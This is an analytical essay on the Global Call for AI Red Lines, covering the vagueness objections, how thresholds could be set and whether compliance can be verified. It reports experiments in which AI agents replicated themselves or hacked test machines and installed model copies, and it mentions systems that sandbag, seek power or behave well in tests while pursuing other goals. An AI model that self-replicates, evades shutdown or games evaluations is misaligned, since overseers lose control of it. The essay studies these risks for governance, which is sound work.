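# The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the objection that red lines are too vague to enforce

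## What did the Global Call ask for, and why did it name no red lines?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (the Call) is a public statement urging governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on what artificial intelligence must never do and what people must never do with it. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting in New York. The organisers use "red line" to mean a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The Call itself contains no red lines. The organisers left the choice to governments, and most of the criticism starts from that decision.

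Three organisations ran the campaign. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) is a Paris non-profit that does technical research and advises policymakers on major AI risks. The Future Society is an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported that more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed. Ten of the signatories were Nobel laureates, including Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, and nine were former heads of state or ministers, including Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed.

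Staff of the leading AI companies signed as individuals, including Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) also mentions scientists at Microsoft. None of these companies signed, and neither did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* pointed out. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did sign as an organisation.

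The Global Call is fewer than 200 words long, and more than half of them describe the danger. The signatories write that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen risks such as engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and human rights violations. They add that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder to exert in the coming years. They ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines that are "clear and verifiable", and to have them working, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

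The signatories also want the red lines to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all advanced developers are accountable to the same thresholds, the measurable points at which a line counts as crossed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies had pledged to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. But each company sets its own, and nothing stops one from setting them too high or not at all. The organisers feared that careful companies would fall behind careless ones, and wanted common rules to prevent it.

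The deadline is less strict than the text of the Call suggests. In the FAQ on the campaign's website, the organisers describe two acceptable outcomes for the end of 2026. Either the UN General Assembly takes up a resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states issues a joint ministerial statement that launches talks on a binding treaty. Negotiations would then be starting around the time when, according to the text, enforcement should already be in place.

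### Uses and behaviours

The FAQ also defines a red line and distinguishes two kinds. A use red line restricts what people may do with AI. The organisers' examples include giving an AI system authority over a nuclear launch, using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and deploying a system that lets users believe they are talking to a human. A behavioural red line restricts what the system itself may do, whoever instructs it. The organisers' examples include systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down at once after humans have lost meaningful control of them.

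The same activity can fall under both kinds of red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion post to the Call on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance as an example. A use red line forbids anyone to deploy a system to watch public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. A behavioural red line requires that the system be unable to do so, even when surveillance would help with a user's legitimate request. An AI agent told to keep a house secure, for example, must still not track the neighbours. The system must also resist "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a model past its safeguards. For impersonation, a use red line forbids a person to direct a system to mimic somebody, and a behavioural red line forbids the system to claim to be human.

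A state can enforce a use red line much as it enforces other laws, by punishing whoever breaks it. The companion post treats behavioural red lines more like the rules against meltdowns in nuclear plants. The developer has to show before deployment that the system will stay inside them, because a fine can't remedy an irreversible loss of control. That requirement is far more demanding, and the objection that red lines are too vague applies more strongly to it. A defence ministry needs no test to understand a ban on handing launch decisions to a machine, but applying a ban on systems "capable of" replicating themselves requires somebody to measure that capability.

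The organisers do not keep the two kinds entirely separate. They list their cyberattack example among the behaviours but label it "cyber malicious use", and it would prohibit the uncontrolled release of attack agents, which is something people do. The self-replication example would prohibit building or deploying systems with a certain ability, whether or not they ever use it. The list grew from eight entries in October 2025 to ten by July 2026, with new ones on children's safety and large-scale persuasion, and the cyber entry gained several specific conditions. These changes fit the organisers' statement that the campaign endorses none of the examples and that talks between scientists and diplomats should produce the real definitions.

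The organisers propose a treaty with three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, robust and auditable verification mechanisms, and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee the treaty. This is a fairly conventional design for an arms control agreement. The Call itself does not list any prohibitions.

### The objection that the Call says almost nothing

The technology site Gizmodo headlined its report *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. It complained that the call offered nothing concrete beyond its three pillars, and that the organisers had left the difficult part to governments with competing motives. Its example was the United States, which had agreed under President Biden to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. By September 2025, however, people in the Trump administration's intelligence community were reportedly annoyed that some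 AI companies would not let them use the companies' tools for domestic surveillance. A government in that position might accept one of the FAQ's examples and refuse another, so a general appeal for "red lines" reveals little about what it would sign.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a more careful version of the argument in October 2025. He said he had read the Call and its website expecting to find a red line, but found none in the text. He thought the Call was hard to distinguish from an appeal for "good AI governance", asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 to govern AI well. The FAQ defined red lines as prohibitions on dangerous uses or behaviours of AI, but this did not help him, because such a prohibition is simply a law about AI.

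To show this, Habryka made up three red lines, which would ban AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population, systems that communicate inaccurate things, and systems that take water from communities short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies with no clear trigger and expected most people behind the Call to oppose them, but he found nothing in the definition that excluded them. He concluded that the organisers supported a fairly narrow set of policies rather than red lines in general, and that they had not established publicly which policies those were.

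The parody has some basis in the text of the Call, which lists mass unemployment and widespread disinformation among the dangers an agreement is supposed to address. One could answer that the FAQ limits red lines to "universally unacceptable risks", and that water use is not among them. A signatory who joined because of worries about jobs could still fairly propose something close to Habryka's first line, although none of the ten examples in the FAQ concerns employment.

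Habryka's most serious warning follows from this. If people signed while imagining very different prohibitions, they may not agree with each other, and the conflict will come out once somebody proposes wording. Some evidence supports him. The organisers note above the FAQ that its answers may not reflect the views of every signatory, so the 300 people have endorsed only the short text, without the definition, the examples or the three pillars. Not everyone endorsed all of that text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully accept the word "soon" in the claim about AI surpassing humans, and that he had a different view of what current models are doing. He signed anyway because he thought the world had done too little about the risks.

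Three days after the launch, the physicist Anthony Aguirre told a meeting at the UN that the Call represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. Aguirre and Habryka can both be right. The signatories agree that some things AI might do are intolerable and that governments should say which. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop they held afterwards. Agreement on those areas is useful, but it falls well short of agreement on what to prohibit within them.

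### Why the organisers left the lines out

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was one of the two lead organisers, replied to Habryka that putting a specific red line into the statement would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". He explained that the core team was too unsure of the wording, and he thought some of the candidate wordings were worse than having no red line. He considered exact wording a delicate matter that should be settled in a dedicated negotiation. He described the Call as the first step and finding the best red lines as the second, and said he had just run a workshop to start on the second.

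The same reasoning shaped how the Call describes the danger. Several readers were disappointed that it does not mention human extinction, which many of its signatories regard as a real possibility. Segerie explained that the team hesitated for a long time before leaving the word out, because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed with it in. The team used "meaningful human control" instead. Early conversations with signatories had suggested that policymakers find this more concrete, and losing control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Even with the softer wording, the coalition took longer to build than some of the team had expected, as they had thought they would finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

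He also rejected the comparison with good governance, arguing that the Call asks for an international agreement rather than a local law, and for hard prohibitions on listed risks rather than a duty to run tests. It also suggests taking the thresholds companies have already written for themselves and making them common and binding. This seems right as far as it goes. Nobody could refuse a request with no content, but somebody who wants AI law to stay national or voluntary has a clear reason not to sign this one. Transformer expected little concrete governance to follow, largely because of American opposition, and cited the Trump administration's complaint that international efforts on AI had too often promoted "burdensome regulations".

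The claim that naming a line would have made the project fail is harder to accept as it stands, because many of the Call's signatories had already signed a statement that named some. According to Transformer, that statement listed bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability). It appears to be the statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, which *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) summarises. A month after the Call, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people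 signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

These examples show that a statement can name a prohibition and still attract many signatories, but not that it could attract the people the Call wanted. The Beijing statement came from AI scientists, who are used to the vocabulary and had met to discuss it. The superintelligence letter was open to the public, and it gained broad support partly by using a term that Segerie himself calls "very blurry". The Call was aimed at former presidents, ministers and diplomats, whose names might influence a foreign ministry. Segerie's account of what they would tolerate rests on his own conversations with them, and there is no obvious way to check it. Naming a red line would plausibly have lost the Call some of its best signatories, but Segerie is guessing when he says it would have killed the project.

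### Starting a treaty without its rules

Another defence, which doesn't depend on what any coalition prefers, is that governments usually open treaty talks before anyone knows what the rules will be. Two countries starting trade talks, for example, agree that they want more trade, but each has industries it wants to protect, so they negotiate the tariff schedule. If governments had to settle the text before they could call for a treaty, few treaties would exist. On this view, leaving the first pillar blank is not a flaw in the Call.

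The pandemic agreement is a fair test because it also began with almost none of its contents settled. In 2021 the member states of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a binding instrument on pandemics, and the World Health Assembly adopted a treaty in May 2025. But the treaty is thin. It contains general commitments to stronger health systems, coordinated finance and a supply network for emergencies, and it states that countries keep control of their own health policy. Negotiators left the most contested part, on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, to an annex to be negotiated later. Some governments had wanted fair access to vaccines, while others had wanted reliable supply chains or money for public health, and they never agreed on the treaty's main purpose.

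The case therefore supports only half of the defence. States can start negotiating without rules, but they seem to need a shared idea of what they are trying to stop, or each will bring its own separate concerns. In nuclear diplomacy, governments disagreed for decades about methods but agreed that they did not want a nuclear war. It is doubtful that the Call supplies a similar shared aim. Its list of dangers runs from engineered pandemics to unemployment. A signatory who wants to keep AI systems from improving themselves and one who wants to keep chatbots from manipulating children both have reasonable aims, but they have different treaties in mind. A negotiation that took on the full list could easily end up like the pandemic talks.

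The replies answer the accusation that the Call is empty, because it asks for something definite enough to refuse, and leaving the wording to negotiators is normal practice. They answer Habryka's warning about the signatures much less fully, because the same breadth that Segerie defends makes it unclear what people signed. Segerie also does not dispute that the vagueness has to end at some point. In an earlier comment he had called the red lines then in circulation "largely vague" and not yet implementable. In November 2026 CeSIA complained that a declaration hosted by French President Macron lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

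A year after the launch, the organisers did name a line. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and the event series AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it can be done safely. They still left the threshold for governments to set. Four days later, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. The Call had 200 names, but the organisers had spent months collecting those before publishing it, so the two counts are not quite comparable. Signing the Call also does not imply support for the new demand, so Mary Robinson and Joseph Stiglitz cannot be counted as supporters of a limit on self-improvement unless they agree to it separately.

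## Can a red line be defined precisely enough to tell when it is crossed?

Governments that distrust each other can keep to a limit only if each expects the other to keep to it too. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people form such expectations when they cannot talk. He asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York without having arranged it, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because they expect each other to choose it. Schelling thought limits in war work the same way. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom.

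Suppose two rival states promise to stop any developer whose systems become too good at copying themselves. A shared test scores that ability from 0 to 100, but the states never agree on which score is too high. A system in the first state then reaches 55. Its government does not want to lose its lead, decides that the danger starts at about 70, and does nothing. The second government had assumed 40, so it sees a broken promise and lets its own developers go ahead, even though neither government has lied. If they had written 50 into the agreement, the first government would have known that its rival would count 55 as a breach, and would have had a good reason to stop the developer. The limit can work even if nothing special happens at 50, as long as each government expects the other to use that number.

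### Habryka's test of the examples

Habryka, who had complained that the Call was empty, argued that almost none of the examples in its FAQ work as red lines. He said a red line needs a threshold that people can identify, and crossing it has to lead to drastic regulatory action. Models keep improving on tests of self-replication, for instance, but he saw no score at which everybody would agree to act. Other examples described things that were already happening, such as mass surveillance with AI and systems that pass as human. He also wrote three parody red lines in the same form as the FAQ's entries.

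UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons. In a thread on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's page on LessWrong, Habryka replied that AI had obviously crossed this line already. He wrote that current systems give some help with biological weapons, though not very much, and that "never" allows none. He asked whether Guterres therefore wanted to ban all AI development immediately.

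Segerie answered that the campaign had not proposed this line. That answers the objection to Guterres's wording, but not to the wording of the campaign's FAQ, which would prohibit deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. The FAQ doesn't specify how much help counts as facilitating either, and the organisers had not changed the word by July 2026.

Habryka's other cases are weaker, because people can break a clear rule. If a government uses AI for mass surveillance, the ban has failed to stop it, but the ban's meaning can still be clear. A violation points to a problem of definition only when people can't agree whether it happened, as with help on weapons. At least one FAQ example, the ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to a machine, passes his test fairly easily.

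### Thresholds by convention

Segerie conceded that red lines on AI behaviour have a problematic grey area. He argued that governments should create a threshold, and did not claim that any of the red lines has a natural one. He said the nuclear and aviation industries work to a figure like a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe for a given plant or plane, even though nothing special happens at that level. He would not care if somebody added or removed a zero. The treaty need not include the number, because a technical body could set it and update it as the science improves.

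This seems right about coordination, as with the score of 50 above, but the number still matters a great deal for safety. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. Over ten years, or 100 developer-years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100, or about 1%. If each developer's yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 9.5%, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be about 0.1%. Two states could coordinate on any of these figures, but if the catastrophe is human extinction, choosing among them may be the most important decision in the treaty.

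A limit of this kind also only works if somebody can measure the risk. Nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and can combine them into an estimate for a plant. Nobody has records like that for AI catastrophes. One of Segerie's own candidate lines would ban deploying any system with "a non-trivial probability of killing everyone", as judged by a panel of experts chosen by an international institution. Experts could easily differ on that probability by a factor of a hundred. States might still accept the panel's ruling as final, which would make it a focal point. But they would have agreed on a procedure rather than a threshold, and each would care very much about who sat on the panel.

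### Narrowing the grey area

In March 2025, before the Call existed, Stuart Russell, Edson Prestes and other supporters of red lines named three properties of a good one in the World Economic Forum article *AI red lines: the opportunities and challenges of setting limits*. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable. Breaking the rule should cause severe harm that clearly violates social norms. The rule should also apply in the same way across contexts, places and times.

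They then listed nine candidates and admitted that several fail. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. A hint that means nothing to a novice might be all a trained chemist needs. Defamation law has grey areas and varies between countries, and the groups that discrimination law protects also vary. Russell and colleagues had therefore largely accepted Habryka's criticism, as it applies to weapons, six months before he made it.

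*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the companion post on the OECD's site, describes how to make a vague line usable. The drafters start with one boundary where the behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely unacceptable. They then shrink the grey area between them by working through specific cases until the remaining ambiguity is negligible.

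The post tries to define a ban on "power-seeking" by an AI system, which is a hard example. It is unclear whether the ban should cover a persuasive answer to a prompt, or an attempt to get more computing power for a user's harmless task. The post proposes a tighter definition, under which a system seeks power if it takes an action that substantially increases its ability to achieve goals in future. Alternatively, the drafters could list special cases.

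The tighter definition helps less than it seems to, because an agent that installs a software package to finish a job also becomes more capable of achieving goals. Whether it has crossed the line depends almost entirely on the word "substantially". The list of cases looks more promising, since courts make words like "reasonable" usable in much the same way, though it takes them many years. The campaign was still at an earlier stage in late 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a closed session at which 76 experts from 16 countries set out to identify the domains of unacceptable risk, a step that comes before sorting cases within them.

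### Self-replication as a test case

The companion post describes self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. If drafters can make any behavioural red line precise, it should probably be this one. The FAQ's version would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

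A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing the Call, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, objected almost at once that the ban might cover evolutionary algorithms. These are ordinary programs that copy and vary candidate solutions to a problem and keep the best ones, and nobody considers them dangerous. Another commenter replied that copying inside such a program is nothing like releasing a clever virus that spreads across the internet, and that anyone can stop the program with a few commands. The organisers surely had this distinction in mind, but it depends on a condition, spreading to other machines, that the FAQ's sentence does not contain.

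Researchers had already announced that AI had crossed the line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They connected each model to software that let it run commands, told it to replicate itself on the same machine, and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9 of 10, and neither ever refused.

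OpenAI and Google had meanwhile reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own, generally stronger models. They had tested separate skills that replication requires, whereas the Fudan team tested the complete task in an easy setting. Much as in the example of the two states, everybody agreed that self-replication was a red line, but each side interpreted it in a way that made its own conclusion correct.

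*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a follow-up by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), gives a working definition of self-replication. The system must autonomously create a separate, running copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it can access. By that definition, 11 of 32 systems could replicate, including one small enough for a personal computer. Segerie, however, did not treat the line as crossed. Replying to a commenter who had cited the 2024 paper, he said it showed that replication was possible in principle, but that current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet.

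The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a much stricter standard. In April 2025, its *RepliBench* divided replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping the copies running while evading human control. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. No model could do everything. None could pass identity checks, for example, which would have kept them out of the ordinary financial system.

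At the other extreme, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades replication on six levels, the lowest of which is copying a file within a working directory, something most computer programs could do.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the most demanding end-to-end test so far. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break into another machine and set up a working copy there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. One small open-weight model also reached 33%, and in a separate run it spread across four machines on three continents in under three hours. The targets were deliberately easy, each with one known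 type of weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the models where to find them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

In the experiment, Claude and GPT installed a copy of an open-weight model from Alibaba. They could not copy themselves, because they run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights. Under a strict definition, the 81% therefore does not count as self-replication, and only the open-weight models replicated themselves.

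| Where the line might lie | Evidence | Had a system crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying its own files | Raizada and colleagues | Yes, by September 2025 |
| Running a separate working copy on the same machine | Pan and colleagues | Yes, by December 2024 |
| Breaking into another machine and running its own weights there | Air and colleagues | Yes, by May 2026, on easy targets |
| Also finding resources and evading human control | UK AISI | Not in April 2025 |

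The FAQ's sentence fits any of these rows. It also leaves "authorization" undefined, which matters because the researchers in all these experiments had asked for the copying. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to observe replication that nobody had requested. They gave models routine work, such as balancing the load on a cluster of machines, and counted forming an intent to replicate as a separate milestone. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models in that study attempted to replicate under pressure from the task. But a competent administrator would often add a copy of a busy service too, so it is debatable whether these attempts were unauthorised.

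The line can still be drawn, and the two-boundary method works fairly well here. Evolutionary algorithms and the routine copying of a service within its own cluster are acceptable, while breaking into somebody's server to run a copy is unacceptable. A ban on systems that can install a working copy of any advanced model on a machine without the owner's consent would separate these cases. It would also rightly cover Claude's 81%, because a copy of somebody else's model can be just as hard to shut down. The drafters would still have to choose a success rate and decide how well defended the target should be, but a technical body could settle both by convention.

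The companies, though, have moved in the other direction. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, but downgraded this capability to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. The Call proposes to build on company thresholds, but two of the leading developers no longer have a self-replication threshold that would stop a release.

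### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

When Habryka asked for specific lines, Segerie pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, as a source of lines that might already be usable. Version 2, from 2025, sets a "Critical" level for self-improvement, at which OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach this level is to be a superhuman research scientist. The other is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

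This is far more precise than anything in the FAQ because it has a baseline, a ratio and a duration. The weakest term is "generational", since a company decides for itself what to call a new generation. The drawback of this precision is that even OpenAI can apply the second criterion only after the fact. If "several months" means three, the company would have gone through about three generations of models before it met the condition. The criterion that could give an earlier warning, a superhuman research scientist, has no numerical threshold.

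A line drawn earlier would have to fall somewhere in a gradual process. One commenter on the LessWrong announcement noted that AI companies already used AI to write code and run evaluations, and asked whether the ban would cover only fully autonomous research. If so, a company could comply by having a human approve whatever the AI decided, which might barely slow the research. By October 2026, Segerie was citing Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. A limit set at 26% would be as arbitrary as one set at 20% or 40%.

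Anthropic's experience shows that people can interpret a threshold differently when it is defined only by a phrase. One of its thresholds was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. By early 2026, most of the automated tests for this had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Five of them thought that such a replacement was already possible or likely within three months. Anthropic went back to those five, reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and recorded the result as 0 of 16. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Smokey This Is Not Nam Or Already Over the Red Line* objected that nobody had questioned the other eleven again. The complaint is fair, but it is at least as worrying that colleagues answering the same question could understand the threshold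 differently, because rival governments certainly could too.

The *Smokey* post argues that this is the usual pattern, with people arguing over definitions after a capability arrives. It also argues that drawing more lines is of little use unless somebody will enforce them. Karl von Wendt, whom the post credits with an earlier list of red lines, replied that he had not meant to define any and had only asked how people could decide when to stop development. But he thought uncertainty about where the danger starts makes it more urgent to draw lines. He would apply them to developers' decisions, such as how much computing power they may use in training and which safety tests they must run. A limit on computing power is easy to state and applies before the system exists. But it is only a proxy for what people fear, and it would need regular revision as developers learn to get more from the same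 hardware.

### What the organisers have sharpened since

The organisers have made some progress with their own examples. In autumn 2025 the FAQ's ban on releasing cyberattack agents was a single sentence. By July 2026 the Global Call for AI Red Lines site listed three cases that the ban must cover at minimum:

- mass social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving up their login details, at a scale and ease that opens it to novices
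- attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure that an AI carries out from start to finish
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws systematically faster than defenders can patch them

The first case still depends on what counts as a novice and as mass scale. The second is close to something a laboratory could test. The third compares two speeds that somebody could measure, although "systematically" leaves room for dispute. All three describe only the unacceptable side of the line, so the organisers have fixed only one of the two boundaries in the companion post's method. They left the self-replication entry unchanged, almost three months after Air and colleagues published their results.

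## Can anyone check that a red line is being kept?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This may be the easiest candidate red line to state, but neither government can see whether the other is keeping it, because nuclear command systems are among the most secret things a state has. Even an inspector inside the command post might learn little. Participants at The Future Society's roundtable in December 2025 warned that it will always be difficult to tell whether a human is weighing a machine's recommendation or "rubber-stamping" it. A general with ninety seconds to approve a plan written by software is still formally in control, but may not have time to weigh it.

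A line can therefore be precise and still have poor observability, meaning that outsiders can't tell when somebody has crossed it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors (average 1.56). They preferred to have accredited third parties do the checking (1.28) rather than state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

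Someone has to notice when a developer or state has crossed a red line. For behavioural red lines, the developer is also supposed to show before deployment that its system will not cross them, which is much harder.

### Noticing that a system has crossed a line

To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff in early 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports five worrying answers. Three people thought the model was likely to be able to do so within three months, with better tools built around it, and two thought it already could.

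Anthropic questioned these five again before it recorded 0 out of 16, partly because some of their answers were inconsistent. For example, some had said that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults. The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same reassuring result as sixteen who put it at zero. Staff read in the questionnaire that it was a main input on whether to rule the threshold out, and its key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". One of the five still did not directly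 answer the question in the second round, so the accurate result was fifteen people below 50% and one missing answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that staff may find an alarming answer harder to give in conversation than on a form.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use is good, but nobody can have it before release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but he thought its system for deciding had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

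A treaty could hardly rely on a method like this. The people judging the model worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release it, and the outside reviewer could publish its review only because the company chose not to veto it. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block publication.

The experts at The Future Society's roundtable listed technical obstacles that better questionnaires would not remove. Advanced models are opaque, and a system might behave well in tests while pursuing other goals elsewhere, in which case current monitoring could miss the breach completely. The infrastructure is also varied and may contain backdoors, so monitoring or blocking one route to money or computing power leaves the others open. A capable system might also persuade a person to get these resources for it.

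Their third obstacle is that limits on computing power, which are otherwise among the easiest to check, can become outdated as training methods improve. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with about a ninth as many operations, and it would fall below the threshold.

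The participants suggested that firms renting out computing power log large jobs, and that developers monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Before deployment, developers would also make cryptographic commitments, which are tamper-proof records of what a system can do. These would stop a company from quietly revising its claims after an accident. But a commitment proves only that nobody has changed the record, which could have been wrong from the start.

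### Showing beforehand that it will not

The usual way to check is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within set limits. A developer might argue that its model is too weak to do the forbidden thing, or that the model could do it but the safeguards will prevent it. The first argument is much easier to make. In April 2025 no model could pass the identity checks that UK AISI included in its replication tests, so a developer could reasonably argue then that its system could not keep itself running on the internet without help. That argument will stop working as models improve, and the developer will then have to rely on its safeguards.

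At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists had already put the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued from that meeting, lists testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to show that a system will not cross a line. These methods differ greatly in difficulty. Developers test their models all the time, but nobody has proved mathematically that a large language model will never help to make a weapon.

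In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the Call's own supporters concede that developers probably can't prove that today's language models will stay within a red line, and they give two reasons. Developers can't trace why these models produce what they do, so they can't make confident numerical claims about them. And even if developers could do the analysis, it would probably show that the model does cross the line, because models learn by imitating people, and people do unsafe things.

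More testing does not solve this. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. That is feasible, but the result applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. People who write jailbreaks look for other inputs and need to find only one that works.

Supporters reply that this is the developer's problem. A nuclear operator has to prove an extremely low chance of failure before switching on a plant, even if it doesn't yet know how to build one that reliable. Society sets the level of safety it needs, and a company that can't meet that level must design something else, perhaps with a new architecture.

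This answers one version of the objection. If nobody can tell whether a system is safe, the rule is still clear that the developer may not deploy it. But the regulator still has to judge the safety case, and METR's review shows how awkward that could be. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but its conclusion probably true. A regulator who took the burden of proof literally would have had to stop Opus 4.6, even though METR thought it posed very little risk of this kind.

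By the supporters' own account, then, a strict red line against weapons help would take almost every current chatbot off the market. That would be a ban on current methods, and I would be surprised if most signatories thought they were asking for one. One stated aim of the Call is to build on companies' existing commitments, and some signatories build these systems for a living. Such a ban might be justified if the alternative is a real chance of extinction, but its supporters would need to argue for it openly. Many experts also seem unsure about rules this strict. Schuett and colleagues' respondents averaged 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment, mainly because they did not trust the methods for estimating risk.

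A weaker standard would avoid the ban. Regulators could accept a safety case based on good testing, several independent safeguards and continued monitoring, and demand near-proof of safety only where a failure would be irreversible. The line would then permit some risk, which fits poorly with the word "never".

### Two weapons treaties

Checking is harder between states, because the state under inspection may be hiding something on purpose. The FAQ's examples of successful cooperation include the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. A reader of the organisers' announcement on LessWrong objected that it was a poor example. The convention contained no verification, and the Soviet Union, which denied having a weapons programme, massively expanded its secret one just after signing. Years later, some of the Soviet biologists explained that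 intelligence officers had hinted that the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification otherwise seemed pointless. The United States had already destroyed its offensive weapons. The lack of inspections therefore let the Soviet Union cheat and gave it a reason to think the United States was cheating too.

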